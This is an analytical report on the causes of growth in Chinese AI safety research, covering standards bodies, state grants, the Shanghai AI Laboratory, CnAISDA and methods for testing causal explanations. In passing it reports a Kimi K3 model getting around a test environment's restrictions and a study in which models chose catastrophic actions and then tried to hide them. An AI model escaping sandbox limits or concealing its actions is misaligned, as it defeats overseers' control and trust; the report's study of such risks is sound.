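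The alliance also helps recruit companies for a safety benchmark run by CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT launched the benchmark in April 2024, five months before version 1.0 of the framework, so the framework cannot have prompted it. Its early tests checked whether models resisted malicious prompts. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. According to *AI Safety in China*, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

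CAICT's evaluations are frontier safety testing, but companies can take part with little risk to their reputations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* found that most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous. For the 2026 round, companies volunteered their models for testing in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow.

CAICT also set different priorities from TC260. In November 2025, two months after version 2.0 had made preventing loss of control a principle, CAICT published a report that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, because it would be very harmful but was unlikely to happen soon. The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. According to the report, Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic law and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. CAICT is a think tank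 that helps to set national AI standards, so its different ranking suggests that university laboratories did not have to follow TC260's list either.

SemiAnalysis's October 2026 count found a matching published safety result for only 31 of 857 Chinese releases, which suggests that the signal to companies was weak as well. China Economic Review reports that researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. Many of the models are older than the framework, but even if only half were released after September 2024 and all 31 results belonged to that half, the rate since then would be about 7 percent.

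DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities but did not disclose the results. The count is therefore a better measure of disclosure than of testing, and it would miss any effect the framework had on what companies do in private.

The count is also a poor guide to how researchers react. A company that publishes a bad result gives its rivals and regulators something to use against it, while a professor who finds the same flaw gets a paper out of it. So a signal too weak to make companies publish could still interest a university group. The count does show that TC260's advice did not make it normal for companies to publish results, even though TC260 told developers in version 1.0 to write detailed test reports and disclose the safety risks of their products.

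### The autumn of 2026

Company practice then changed quickly. Thorbecke wrote in December 2026 that Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests for frontier risks. DeepSeek had commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot had reduced the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba had kept the most powerful version of its latest model closed.

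All of this became public within about eleven weeks of version 3.0, but the framework is only one possible reason. Concordia's newsletter reported Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, which Thorbecke counts as part of the same trend, four days before version 3.0 came out. Moonshot may also have been responding to an incident in August, when its Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese officials had also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a company that expects to be regulated may want to show that it can regulate itself. Thorbecke attributes the trend to both the debate abroad and growing pressure at home.

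### Commitment or influence without rules

Sheehan and Singer see the framework as a sign that officials are starting to act on frontier risks. They think its main audience is Chinese, because it has already led to domestic standards and the regulator released version 2.0 at a domestic event instead of at the UN a week later. Each version makes it harder for officials to dismiss these risks as science fiction. The regulator has also begun to apply the framework's ideas elsewhere. In May 2026 it issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior and list "operational loss of control" as a risk.

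Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator was in no hurry to write more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and that a yearly update from TC260 let the regulator keep its influence with little effort. On this view, the list of risks grows because each new version needs new material, and companies can adopt as much or as little of it as they like. The publication record up to September 2026 and the low priority that CAICT gave to loss of control both fit this explanation better than they fit a settled commitment across the state.

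The two explanations are partly compatible. A regulator that wants to stay influential has to keep up with the technology, so it needs people who understand deceptive models and biological risk. That gives scientists some work even if no binding rule follows. But the work is mostly advice and drafting, which a few dozen people can do, and it would not by itself produce 57 papers a month. A binding standard that required every large model to pass a test for loss of control would create much more work for them, because every developer would have to test each new model. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the Chinese government has raised frontier safety for discussion but has not decided what to do about it.

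## Research money, universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

TC260's framework recommends research but provides no funding for it. Grants are a more direct way for the state to increase the number of safety papers. If official concern about AI safety caused the growth, laboratories should have received some state money for safety research.

### How the state pays for AI research

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which is under the science ministry, is a main source of grants for basic research. For its general grants, scientists propose their own topics and other scientists judge the proposals. It also issues calls for proposals on subjects it chooses, sometimes together with a company.

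The central government also runs larger national programs. One, for "next-generation" AI, opened a new round in June 2026, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026). The full guide is behind a login page, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the program is for safety.

Local governments fund institutes and run their own grant programs. The Carnegie Endowment credits the 2017 national AI plan with mobilizing ministries, research institutions and local governments. At the time, Chinese leaders thought of AI mainly in terms of uses such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. The state was therefore funding AI research on a large scale before officials had reason to worry about chatbots.

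Several local governments mentioned safety early. Sixth Tone reported that some of the policies on AGI and large models from Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu called for research on aligning AGI with human intentions. Beijing's city government also wanted benchmarks for evaluating safety. It issued its first such policy in May 2023, five months before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. However, the local policies were mostly about developing AI faster.

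### The first grants for alignment

In December 2023 the NSFC announced a small program for basic research on generative AI. Its call, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, offered six one-year grants of 500,000 yuan each, starting in March 2024, for a total of 3 million yuan (about $400,000).

Two of the six topics concerned safety. One was aligning large models with human values, using methods that would also withstand attack. The other was automatically evaluating what models produce for harmlessness, accuracy, usefulness, logic and other qualities. The remaining topics were how abilities emerge in large models, new architectures, cheaper training, and uses in fields such as finance and medicine. If the NSFC funded one project on each topic, the two safety projects received 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in total.

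The call for applications does not name recipients. Any university registered with the NSFC could compete, and Hong Kong Baptist University invited its staff to apply through its research institute in Shenzhen. A list of the winners would show whether the money drew new people into AI safety or went to professors who already worked on it.

Around the start of 2024, Concordia AI judged that China had made no major state investment in safety research through NSFC grants, government plans or pilot projects, and the new program was too small to change that judgment. Its May 2024 survey described the alignment grants as the NSFC's first and listed two other calls with some safety content. One offered 20 million yuan across 11 topics, one of which covered data poisoning, hidden backdoors and similar attacks. The other, run with the telecom company China Unicom, offered 2.6 million yuan per project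 on 19 topics, including a speech model whose developers would have to consider value alignment and bias. If each topic in a call received equal money, and the speech topic had one project, the three calls together provided about 5 million yuan, or $750,000, for safety.

Concordia notes that the NSFC had issued similar calls in 2022 and 2023, so the 20-million-yuan call was not a response to the events of October 2023 either.

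### A larger call after the Third Plenum

The NSFC's next relevant program was much bigger. In November 2024, four months after the Third Plenum, it invited proposals on data science and AI in *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南*. It planned to spend 35 million yuan on 10 to 15 projects lasting two years from January 2025. Three of the 12 topics came under the heading "AI governance and safety":

- assessing the safety and privacy risks of AI agents, including groups of agents that work together
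- making models inherently safe and controllable, by finding out why they are vulnerable and detecting abnormal behavior
- identifying AI-generated content and aligning models with human values, including red teaming

A quarter of the topics in this call were about safety, not far below the third of research budgets that Yao and his coauthors had requested for safety and ethical use a year earlier. But this was one call, and its safety topics were broad. For example, the topic on controllable models also covers watermarks and copyright protection, which have little to do with severe risks.

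The table compares the calls whose total and list of topics are both known. The last column assumes each topic in a call received the same amount.

| Call | Project dates | Total, million yuan | Safety topics | Safety's part, million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC, generative AI | March 2024 to February 2025 | 3 | 2 of 6 | 1 |
| NSFC, data science and AI | January 2025 to December 2026 | 35 | 3 of 12 | about 8.8 |
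| Shanghai, large models | July 2025 to June 2026 | up to 9 | 1 of 9 | up to 1 |

The NSFC's targeted funding for AI safety rose from 1 million yuan for one year to about 4.4 million a year. The timing of the increase fits the Third Plenum, but the NSFC did not cite the plenum in the call. It justified the program by pointing to China's shortage of original AI research, the high cost of training models, and incomplete rules for governance and safety, among other problems.

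The increase is too small to explain the growth in papers. With 10 to 15 projects spread over 12 topics, about three or four would be on safety. Even if each of those teams published ten frontier safety papers a year, which would be a lot, together they would add about three papers a month, while Chinese output rose by 39 a month between 2024 and April 2026. The grants began only in January 2025, so they could have contributed only a few quick papers to the doubling that Concordia recorded by June.

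A call for proposals can influence people who do not win a grant. Every applicant has to write a plan for safety research, and some of those rejected may carry out their plans with other money. Professors who never apply still learn that the NSFC considers alignment a fit subject for a grant. The figure of three papers a month counts only what the money could fund directly, so the total effect of the call could be larger.

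### Did researchers follow the money?

The mix of topics offers another test. If targeted grants steered researchers, papers should have concentrated on the best-funded subjects after the money arrived.

The first alignment grants came too late to explain the early alignment research. Alignment was already the most common subject in Concordia's database in May 2024, only two months after those grants began. The papers must have relied on other funding or on researchers' spare time. Fu Jie, the interpretability researcher who could not get enough funding, told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that safety research had so far depended largely on people's own motivation and voluntary effort.

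Interpretability fits less well with the view that money drives research. The NSFC has a major program on explainable and general-purpose AI, and it issued its 2023 call in March, before the scientists' statements and Xi's initiative (NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023)). The program was still running in 2026, and that year's call, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), lists poor robustness and poor explainability as reasons for the research. Yet in May 2024 Concordia found much less work on interpreting frontier models than on other safety topics.

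This is partly because Concordia left out studies of smaller models, which were the subject of much Chinese interpretability research. The program is also less about safety than its name suggests. It supports theories of why deep learning works and applications of AI in science. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects* encourages uses in biology, health and materials research, so a professor could use a grant to predict the properties of alloys.

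### What state funding in a paper can show

Most Chinese academic science depends on the state, so most safety papers from Chinese universities will acknowledge a state grant. Papers on image recognition and crop yields will too. An acknowledgment becomes informative only through a comparison:

F = (share of safety papers with state funding) / (share of other AI papers with state funding)

If 90 percent of both kinds of paper acknowledge a state grant, F equals 1, and the funding does not explain why some researchers chose safety. An F above 1 might suggest that the funding mattered, but it could also mean only that safety researchers are more likely than other researchers to work at universities rather than companies.

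The title of a grant is more useful than its mere existence for judging whether state money steered researchers toward AI safety. *“听其言，观其行”* (Lü, Li, Wang and colleagues, Tsinghua University, 2025) reviews ways to measure the values that large models express, and acknowledges two state grants. One, from the national AI program, is for research on ethics, evaluation and standards in social experiments with AI. The other, an NSFC grant for young scientists, is for a study of how reputation management affects public acceptance of digital government. The first might have led the team toward the subject. The second almost certainly did not, but a simple count of state-funded safety papers would treat the two grants alike.

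General grants let researchers choose their own topics. A professor with such a grant could have switched from image recognition to jailbreaks in 2023 because of ChatGPT, or because Yao had called the risks serious, and the state would have paid for the resulting paper in either case. Targeted grants are better evidence of a state effect because the funder chooses the subject, but they may still go to teams that would have done the work anyway. Some programs tend to fund existing lines of research. The NSFC meant its November 2024 program to bring together China's leading teams, and the 2026 call on explainable AI reserves its larger grants for applicants with strong earlier results.

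The distinction between targeted calls and general grants can hide some of the state's influence. A reviewer who has read the Third Plenum decision of July 2024 may score a proposal on deceptive models more generously, even if it is for a general grant. A count of targeted calls would miss this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to compare the success rates of safety proposals and other AI proposals before and after the decision.

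### Who does the work

Of the 28 key groups in Concordia's July 2026 report, 20 are at universities. The earlier survey, from May 2024, listed 11 groups. In eight of them, at least one researcher guiding the safety work had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked among the top 2 percent of scientists in the field by citations. Most of the 11 groups were in Beijing and Shanghai.

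Scientists with such records can usually get grants for whatever they want to study, so they did not have to wait for a safety program. This helps explain how output could more than double by early 2024 with almost no targeted money. Their access to grants also lets them leave safety research without losing their jobs. A professor who took up jailbreaks because the papers were easy to publish can return to another subject when those papers become harder to publish.

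Companies pay for some of the university work. Ding Ning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lists a project for ByteDance, running from December 2024 to December 2025, on testing and improving the safety of large models. Liu Gongshen's page at Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists a joint research center on AI and anquan with Ant Group, a financial technology company, that began in December 2023. Fu had found industry money especially hard to get, but his experience may not have been typical, or companies may have become more generous since then. The government's mandatory assessments may also create some of the demand for such contracts.

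### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the largest single contributor in Concordia's figures. According to EconoTimes, it co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers. If that share applied in April 2026, about six of the month's 57 papers had an author there. Removing them would leave 51, still about seven times the monthly average for 2023, so most of the growth happened elsewhere.

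The government backs the laboratory mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical advances. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes, notes that safety is not the laboratory's stated focus. The laboratory's safety research probably grew out of its general work on testing and building models. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform that includes other groups' tests of truthfulness and resistance to attack. A team that already measures models' abilities can use many of the same tools to measure their dangers. When the laboratory released a new large model, it also described how it had trained the model to follow human intentions and avoid harmful content.

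By May 2024, before Zhou Bowen first appeared as director, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published SALAD-Bench, a test set that covers biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. They had also developed a way to rewrite requests as computer code, to test whether a model's safety training still worked when requests didn't look like ordinary language.

Under Zhou, the laboratory moved from testing chatbots toward managing the most severe risks. Besides its July 2025 framework with Concordia, it published tests of existing models, and it ran some of them with Inspect, the software of Britain's AI Security Institute, as AI Frontiers reported. Zhou probably had a part in this expansion, but laboratories in several countries were publishing similar frameworks by then, so a different director might have approved one too. (Concordia both worked on the framework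 and counts the laboratory's papers, which is a reason to want a second count.)

The state's contribution is easier to see in the laboratory's existence than in its choice of subjects. Government money pays for more staff and computing power than few university groups can match, which let the laboratory build large test sets without first winning a safety grant. There is less evidence that its funders demanded safety research. In April 2025 the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission and the laboratory jointly issued a call for basic research on large models (*关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知*, 2025). It offered 500,000 yuan per project, for up to two projects on each of nine technical topics, and another million yuan for the best project on a topic.

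Only one of the nine topics, on detecting AI-generated images, text and other content, named a safety risk. Another, on tracing a model's knowledge to its sources, could help with interpretability. Most of the rest were about making AI more capable, including models that improve themselves as conditions change and agents that plan over long periods with greater autonomy. A year earlier in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists had listed autonomous self-improvement among the things no AI should do.

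The laboratory had an unusual amount of control over these projects. Applicants delivered their proposals to its building, and winners had to agree with the laboratory on what they would produce and how to evaluate the results. Either Zhou or the city could easily have used the program to spread safety research to other institutions, but they used it mainly to advance the technology.

### Little money outside the institutions

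In *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argued that philanthropy in China is weak and that safety researchers have to work within a system the state dominates. He said independent researchers have "basically no money".

Chinese donors give large sums. Social organizations and Red Cross bodies received an estimated 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, according to figures from Tsinghua University and the data firm Yishan cited by EconoTimes. One thousandth of the research donations would exceed the amount for safety in the NSFC's November 2024 call. The figures do not show how much reached AI safety, so they cannot confirm Corvino's description, but they suggest that the shortage depends more on where donors send their money than on how much they give. Companies gave more than three quarters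 of the total, and a company that wants a good relationship with the government has an obvious reason to fund a famous university rather than a few researchers worried about humans losing control of AI.

The law makes it difficult for foreign donors to fill the gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or file temporary activities through a Chinese partner. An organization that does neither may not work in China or pay others to work there on its behalf. Money for temporary activities must pass through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. An American foundation could not support independent researchers in Beijing with a simple grant, as it could in London.

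In 2023 China's legislature amended the Charity Law to state that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The amendment could make a cautious donor hesitate to fund a group that criticizes a technology the party promotes, though it does not forbid charities from funding research on loss of control of AI. Corvino thinks the funding structure and the nonprofit rules together favor work inside established institutions.

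The grant rules also make researchers depend on institutions. Both NSFC calls with alignment topics excluded postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and anyone without an employer registered with the foundation. NSFC's 2026 application rules let unaffiliated scientists in China apply for general grants and one type of grant for young scientists, but only if a registered institution, such as a university, agrees to take responsibility and signs a contract with them.

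These obstacles rule out private philanthropy as a major cause of the growth. They also give senior professors and officials more power over the field than their counterparts have in countries where young researchers can apply to foundations. If a department head thinks loss of control over AI is a foolish subject, a student who wants to study it has few other sources of funding.

Safety work can also be funded by selling services. More than 6,000 companies have gained approval to offer AI products to the public. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that promise to guide companies through the filing process, and firms whose main business is safety testing. Because the regulator's assessments are mostly about content, there is more demand for help with content filters than for studies of whether a chatbot would deceive its makers.

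## Scientists who advise the state

Some scientists who warned about AI also hold official posts, so it is hard to treat their warnings and the state's signals as separate causes. Xue Lan chaired the science ministry committee that wrote China's 2021 ethical norms for AI. Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning lectured to the Politburo. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and leads a group that drafts national safety standards.

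### Where "human control" came from

The 2021 norms apply to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), includes the sentence "Ensure that AI is always under human control." Xi used almost the same words in his 2023 initiative. By then, Xue, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, had begun to sign the scientists' statements.

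Xi was the source of part of the idea behind an expert's warning that seemed to reach him in two years. In October 2018 he told the Politburo to ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official report. Less than eight months later, the science ministry's committee published eight principles for AI. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, lists "secure/safe and controllable" among them. The committee then presented its 2021 norms as a more detailed way to carry out those principles and the government's 2017 AI plan.

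The experts did add something to Xi's request for work on potential risks in AI development. In 2019 the committee narrowed it to "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", in DigiChina's *Translation* of the principles. In 2021 it added the sentence on human control. But that sentence follows a list of people's rights to refuse an AI service, stop using it or shut it down. The committee said it had considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, so it may not have been thinking mainly of AI escaping its developers' control. It set no penalties for breaking the norms.

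### Two lectures to the Politburo

Gao lectured at the October 2018 session, and Zheng lectured at the one in April 2025. Both also offered advice. The official report of the later session mentions Zheng's "suggestions for work" (translated by CSET, 2025), but neither session's report describes the lecturers' recommendations. Most of Xi's 2018 speech was about economic growth and mastering core technologies. Gao was already a government adviser by then, as a member of the committee formed that year to help carry out the national AI plan.

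A scientist who lectures to the leaders has their attention for an afternoon. These study sessions also help to build consensus, send signals to lower officials and improve the leaders' image, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, cited by DigiChina. A lecturer may therefore be explaining a policy that the leaders have already chosen. The effects of a session can also take years to appear. For example, a ministry's 2021 policy on blockchain quoted a study session from 2019, according to ChinaTalk.

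The lecturers' best-known warnings came after their lectures. Gao's paper on catastrophic risks appeared in 2021, and Zheng warned about self-improving AI three months after he met the Politburo. They may have given the leaders the same warnings in private. Zheng may also have felt freer to discuss loss of control once the Politburo had talked about AI risks. The public record is consistent with both possibilities.

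### A scientist in charge of safety standards

TC260 set up its AI safety working group in March 2026. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing handled most of this work. Concordia AI lists four vice-chairs under Zhou. They come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, the think tank CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state center that evaluates information security. Zhou is the only one of the five who runs an AI laboratory.

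At the group's first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later TC260 published its priorities for the year:

- grading AI applications by security risk
- assessing how mature organizations' AI security is
- chatbots that imitate people
- AI agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Loss of control is not on the list, although TC260 proposed a guide to guardrails in January 2025 partly to deal with it. In May 2026 the group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people from over 200 organizations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Zhou can raise a subject there, but many others must agree before it becomes a standard.

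Suppose the group adopts a standard on deceptive models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory then publishes more papers on deception. An analyst could credit the state, because TC260 issued the standard, or a senior scientist, because Zhou proposed it and runs the laboratory. Both explanations would be right, but listing the papers under each would count them twice.

### Who pressed for CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best-documented case of scientists and officials acting together. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They credit a small group of "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until officials take it up. The group included Andrew Yao, Xue, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy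 of Sciences, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a research center at Tsinghua.

The model for a Chinese AI safety institute came from foreign governments. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At the BAAI conference the following June, the American scientist Max Tegmark raised the possibility of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese panelists responded warmly. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that same month. These events preceded the Third Plenum, so the party's call there for AI safety oversight cannot have given the scientists the idea.

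The plenum probably helped them, because some people took it as a sign that the leadership might support an institute. Several groups began competing to become that institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent it. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one CnAISDA later used, but months passed without an official announcement.

Foreign governments also gave China a practical reason to create a safety institute. In November 2024 the new international network of safety institutes met in San Francisco. China was not among its ten founding members, though some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting as individuals. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that China could not join formally at least partly because it had no institute. An official could therefore want to create one without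 being worried about AI.

CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025 as a network of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This meant the government did not have to choose one institution over the others, and Canada, France and India had already set up their institutes in a similar way. Zeng's Beijing institute was not a member, but his employer, the Academy's Institute of Automation, was. The name also shows some compromise, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

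### What the government approved, and what CnAISDA can do

At first only CnAISDA's own supporters said that it had official backing. Fu wrote that it had been "established with government support". Singer and colleagues could not determine which department had given that support, but thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency. Concordia AI reported that in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a center at the NDRC, said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Huo's wording fits the view that the experts took the lead and officials agreed, but a government that wanted the body to look independent to foreigners might choose the same words.

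The government does not seem to have approved any money for CnAISDA. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. CnAISDA launched without a budget or staff of its own and still had neither later in 2025, when AI Frontiers called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". It can represent China abroad, advise officials and hold events. In its founding document, CnAISDA urges countries to spend more on safety research, but it has no grants to offer.

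CnAISDA therefore can't have paid for any of the growth in papers. Its members do publish safety research, some of it connected to the scientists who founded the network. Xu Wei, the vice dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua and one of CnAISDA's leaders, helped guide a March 2025 study that put 12 language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI, many of the models chose catastrophic actions and then tried to hide them. The paper came out a month after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, so Xu's team must have started it before the launch.

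By 2026, CnAISDA had become a smaller part of a larger system. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo describes a spread-out network in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tests while groups in Beijing work on defining risks and on international standards. He found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal power to demand access to a company's model before release. So nobody in the network is known to have this power, which would make China's system comparable to a regulator's.

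Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Twenty-nine countries founded the organization in July 2026. But it mostly provides training and infrastructure for developing countries, and no major Western democracy has joined, so it is poorly placed to deal with the British or American institutes. CnAISDA still took part in the World AI Conference that July.

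### If scientists move policy

The simplest way to draw the scientists' influence has two routes:

- scientists' warnings → research
- scientists' warnings → official policy → research

In the longer route, policy is a mediator. If both routes exist, then

total effect of the warnings = direct effect + (effect of warnings on policy × effect of policy on research)

Suppose a warning leads directly to four papers a month and raises the chance of a new grant program by 50 percentage points. If the program would produce six papers a month, the warning's expected effect is 4 + 0.5 × 6, or seven papers a month. An analyst who compares only periods with the same policy will find four, because that comparison leaves out the three expected from the warning's effect on policy.

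Holding policy constant can cause a further error. For example, a city might fund safety research only if its scientists warn about AI or a local company releases an alarming model. Funded cities without a warning must then have had an alarming model, which also gives local researchers something to study. Comparing them with funded cities where scientists did speak up would make the warnings look less effective than they were.

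Evidence that scientists changed a policy doesn't by itself show that they increased research, because the policy must also have led to more research. Even if Yao had persuaded officials in Beijing by 2023, grants could have funded few papers before 2025, because the science foundation's first alignment grants were worth only about 1 million yuan.

There is fairly good evidence that experts can change Chinese policy. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and party ideology shape how the problem is defined. Scholars, companies and journalists then debate solutions, and ministries turn some of these into rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers, but Sheehan found that most of the activity on AI rules up to 2023 took place in the last two, the debate and the ministries.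 For example, academics and journalists documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for delivery workers, and regulators added protections for workers to their 2021 rules.

That example concerns an existing harm to workers. There is less evidence that scientists influenced the state on frontier risks. After TC260 published its first safety framework, experts at a national laboratory in Beijing discussed it in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. Concordia AI reported that they quoted the scientists' Venice statement and the Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In his 2025 speech, Huo praised Zhou's "45-degree law", the principle that safety should keep pace with capability. These cases show that some officials and state experts had read the scientists' arguments and found them useful.

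In November 2026 the party's main theoretical journal warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", a term that Gao and Huang Tiejun had used in their 2021 paper. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the idea originated abroad, and by then the heads of Chinese AI companies were openly discussing models that improve themselves, so the editors need not have taken it from Gao.

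### If the state chooses who speaks

The arrow between scientists and policy can also point the other way:

- state priorities → which scientists speak, and what they say → research
- state priorities → grants and rules → research

If state policy acts through senior scientists, they are a mediator, and part of their apparent effect on the growth of AI safety research belongs to the state. State priorities would also be a confounder. If officials promote a scientist who warns about AI and also fund safety research, students may enter the field because of the funding but appear to be following the scientist.

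Officials control many of the positions from which scientists speak. The science ministry created Xue's committee, and the Politburo decides who lectures to it. University presidents are generally party officials, and Singer and colleagues note that this keeps research priorities in line with national goals. In Sheehan's funnel model, experts debate a problem after party ideology has defined it, and nobody seriously considers a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes. A warning that AI might escape human control is acceptable partly because the party also wants control.

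But the state can choose which scientists get a platform without shaping their beliefs. Yao began to speak about these risks around 2020, when the leadership had shown little interest in them. In 2025 the Politburo invited Zheng, who had not spoken publicly on frontier safety, although it could have invited Yao or Xue. Leaders who wanted to amplify the warnings would probably have picked someone known for giving them. Zheng's university is also not a member of CnAISDA, which weakens Singer and colleagues' suggestion that the group influenced Xi's remarks at that session.

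Scientists and the state may have influenced each other at different times. Xi asked for controllable AI in 2018, the experts turned this into "human control" by 2021, and Xi adopted their wording in 2023. A causal diagram can show these steps clearly if it dates each statement. A diagram with one box for "scientists" and one for "the state" would need arrows in both directions, and a simple comparison of warnings, policies and paper counts could not separate the two effects.

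### How much authority the advisers have

Some analysts doubt that the scientists have changed policy much. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that academics were still debating AI governance intensely but seemed to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". That comment was mainly about binding rules, so experts could still have influenced TC260's voluntary framework, which research institutions helped to write.

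In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee (2026) argues that the main tension in Chinese AI policy is between control and speed. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator want to protect the party's hold on information and social order. The NDRC and the industry ministry want companies and citizens to adopt AI quickly, with a target of more than 90 percent adoption of the newest devices and agents by 2030. Lee judges that the people who worry about frontier risks have "far less institutional authority" than either side.

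A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, supports this judgment. It lists six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, which includes fake videos of leaders that could cause unrest. Chen wanted stronger party leadership and better monitoring, and did not propose slower development. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the Asia Society collection with Triolo, reports that people close to the regulators told him "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

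Lee's judgment is about authority, but people with little authority can still have influence if they work inside powerful organizations. CnAISDA has some form of government support, the internet regulator oversees TC260, and the industry ministry oversees CAICT. So far, though, the advisers have mostly obtained things that require little of the government: a sentence on human control with no penalties attached, a network without a budget, and the chair of a group whose first priorities were mostly other topics. The sentence may be enough for a professor who wonders whether loss of control is a respectable subject, but a company that would have to pay for the tests can wait until there is a rule.

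## Evidence that could tell the causes apart

Dates and yearly totals cannot separate the scientists' influence from the state's, because the main statements came within weeks of each other and often involved the same people. More detailed data could separate them where the explanations imply different results. The table lists, for each explanation, what we should find if it accounts for most of the growth.

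| Evidence | Scientists' warnings | State signals | Worldwide trend | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | New papers three to nine months after a warning | Three to nine months after an official text where researchers already have money, two to four years where they need new grants | Soon after new models or foreign results, as in other countries | Partly |
| Groups that grow first | Students, coauthors and colleagues of the scientists who warned | State-backed institutes, and universities in cities with safety programs | Groups that already studied language models or robustness, especially with foreign coauthors | Yes |
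| Topics | Deception, self-improvement, loss of control | Whatever official texts name, including content control and emergency response | The same topics as abroad, at the same time | Yes |
| Funding acknowledgments | General grants | Grants aimed at safety | General grants or company money | Only about the state |
| Citations | Statements and papers by senior Chinese scientists | Party documents, the TC260 framework, national standards | Foreign papers and test sets | Yes |
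| China's share of world output | Rises after warnings | Rises after official texts | Stays level, apart from the general growth of Chinese AI research | Only about the worldwide trend |

The best evidence for distinguishing Andrew Yao's influence from Xi Jinping's is which research groups grew first and what they studied. China's share of world output is easiest to measure, but it can't distinguish the two. A group's growth helps only if the group is close to just one of the supposed causes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed and its director warns about severe risks, so its growth is consistent with both explanations.

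The rows may also support different causes. For example, a student could take a topic from an American paper, pay for the work with a state grant, and feel safe choosing it because Yao had called the problem serious.

### Breaks in the monthly count

An interrupted time series compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend would have led us to expect. The usual equation is

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ

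Here Yₜ is the number of papers in month t, and T is the first month in which an effect could appear. Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from then on. b is the earlier trend, c is the sudden jump, and d is the change in the trend afterward. The analyst should choose T from the expected delay before looking at the counts, since otherwise it is easy to pick the month with the biggest jump.

The method needs monthly counts made under the same rules, preferably for at least two years before and after the event. Concordia AI's database, which begins in April 2023, covers only six full months before the events of October 2023 and fifteen before the Third Plenum. Researchers could extend it back to 2021 by applying the current rules to older papers, and could then also study the release of ChatGPT.

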